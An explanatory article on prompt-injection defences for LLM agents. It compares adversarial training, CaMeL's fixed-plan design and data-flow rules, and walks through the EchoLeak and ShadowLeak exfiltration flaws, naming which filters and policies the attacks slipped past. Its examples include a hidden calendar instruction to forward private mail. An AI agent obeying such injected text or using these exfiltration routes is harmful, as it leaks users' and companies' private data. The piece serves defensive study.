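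When an attack's success rate falls sixfold, an attacker who keeps trying until something works needs about six times as many attempts. That could be enough to protect an ordinary inbox from a criminal looking for easy targets, but it would matter much less to someone using cheap, automated attempts to steal a valuable trade secret.

Adversarial training made some attacks on Gemini much less successful, but it didn't consistently increase the number of queries needed to prepare them. TAP needed 4,320 queries to build its best calendar attack against Gemini 2.0 but only 2,160 against the adversarially trained Gemini 2.5, and the attack on 2.5 still worked nearly every time. For email, Actor-Critic needed 540 queries against Gemini 2.0 and 1,560 against Gemini 2.5, where it succeeded less often.

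Training also works better with other defences. In the calendar test, Shi and colleagues added a warning not to reveal private data. The warning accounted for most of the reduction in leaks, but training still removed over 40% of the leaks that remained.

Safeguards outside the model can also help a great deal, as Anthropic's did for Opus 4.8 in the browser. But Shi and colleagues suspect that the warning and the classifiers they tested overfit to a simple setting in which the attacker needs only one extra function call. An attack that chains several calls might get past them. Such defences also depend on a model to recognise or resist the attack.

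### CaMeL, step by step

An application can instead limit what happens when the model is fooled. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text should be unable to trigger any consequential action. The paper describes six designs that follow this principle to some degree.

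One of the simpler designs suits an assistant that has to find this month's invoices and send them to the accounts department. A separate model with no tools reads each file and answers only yes or no as to whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can still be wrongly counted as an invoice, but it can't affect how the assistant handles any other file.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), handles more varied tasks by having a model write a program. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate this approach with a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe. Suppose that a stranger has put an invitation in the user's calendar, with a hidden instruction to forward the user's private mail:

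1. A planning model receives the user's request. It knows what tools are available but hasn't seen the calendar.
2. The planner writes a short program that reads today's calendar, asks a second model to format the entries, and emails the result to John Doe.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the first line and stores the calendar entries in a variable. The planner never sees them.
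4. The interpreter passes the entries to the second model, which is "quarantined", meaning that it has no tools. The stranger's instruction may fool this model, but the model can only return text.
5. The interpreter emails that text to John Doe. No line of the program reads the user's mail or writes to anyone else, so the private mail stays where it is.

This protection doesn't depend on recognising the attack, so the stranger gains nothing by trying 200 wordings of the instruction to forward mail. Untrusted text can't change which actions the program may take or the rules for choosing between them, a property security researchers call control-flow integrity.

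The stranger can still influence the data that flows through the program. The quarantined model might add a false meeting to the schedule, and John Doe would receive the schedule from an address he trusts. The risk is greater when the user asks the assistant to reply to an email with whatever information the sender wants. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues say that even with a fixed plan, a malicious email could make the assistant look up extra sensitive information and hide it in the reply.

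CaMeL also has policies that restrict where data may go. These can block some leaks, but somebody has to write rules that separate legitimate disclosures from harmful ones. Adversarial training is still useful, because a quarantined model that resists injection is less likely to corrupt the data.

### What the fixed plan costs

The share of tasks that CaMeL prevents an agent from completing depends on how often the agent must read something before the right action is clear. On AgentDojo, where an agent can plan most tasks from the user's request, Li and colleagues say that CaMeL achieves near-zero attack success while still completing many tasks. On AgentDyn, it completed no tasks with any of the four models in their main comparison. The benchmark's design partly explains this result, since every AgentDyn task requires the kind of replanning that CaMeL rules out. A company with a narrower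 product might lose far fewer tasks, and it could estimate the loss by checking how many of its users' requests an agent could plan in advance.

Computer use looks especially difficult for this approach, because an agent normally has to look at the screen before deciding where to click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), some of whom helped develop CaMeL, have the planner write branches for everything it expects might happen. For example, the program might close a cookie banner if one is visible. These plans average about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. Roughly half of each plan consists of fallbacks that the agent doesn't use on a given run.

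On OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, the design kept up to 57% of frontier models' performance and improved smaller open models' performance by up to 19%. Foerster and colleagues count a task as solved if at least one of several independent attempts succeeds, so a product that gets only one attempt could do worse. The design also introduces a new weakness. Misleading content on the screen can make the quarantined model report the wrong thing and send the program down the wrong branch. An attacker can't add a branch but may be able to choose among the existing ones.

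Restrictions on data don't always reduce the number of completed tasks. *Environment Steering* (2026) tested another system of data-flow rules with five models. On AgentDojo, the rules raised average task success by 12.7% and lowered the attack success rate by 23.7%. On AgentDyn, the improvements were 6.5% and 40.9%. But the rules blocked some safe actions by Kimi K2.5, which already did nearly perfectly on AgentDojo without them.

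### EchoLeak

A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails and files, shows how several layers of protection can fail together. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs found that an outsider could make Copilot leak internal data by sending an employee a single email. The employee didn't have to click on anything, but did have to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email.

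Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, use Aim Labs' disclosure to explain which protections failed:

- Microsoft's classifier for prompt injection missed the email, which looked like an ordinary business message to a person.
- A filter that removed external links from Copilot's answers didn't recognise every form of link.
- The content security policy, which limits the sites from which Copilot's interface can load material, allowed a trusted Microsoft service that could pass the data on to an outsider.

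Only the first of these protections depended on interpreting the email's meaning. The link filter and the content security policy applied fixed rules, the kind of safeguard David C recommends. Persuasive wording can't override fixed rules, but they protect only against the routes their designers anticipated.

Microsoft fixed the Copilot flaw, CVE-2025-32711, on its own servers in May 2025, and Aim Labs published its findings in June. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft said it knew of no attacks on customers that used the flaw. Reddy and Gujral say the patches reportedly let companies stop Copilot from using external messages in certain contexts. This blocks some attacks, but Copilot may then miss information the user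 needs.

*How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, July 2025) says the company tries to design products so that a successful injection does no harm, rather than relying on blocking every injection. For example, it limits which files Copilot can read and blocks known routes for sending data out. When someone reports one of these routes, Microsoft also looks for variants. EchoLeak shows how hard variants are to find, since the attack used a form of link that the existing filter had missed.

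A fixed plan like CaMeL's wouldn't necessarily have stopped EchoLeak either. The leak happened when Copilot's answer appeared on the employee's screen, so the design would also have needed to control what an answer could make the browser load. Even with that control, the design wouldn't have stopped ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent that researchers reported in June 2025 and OpenAI fixed in early August. The agent itself could send data from a user's Gmail account to an outsider. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so neither the user's browser nor their employer's security software would necessarily have detected it.
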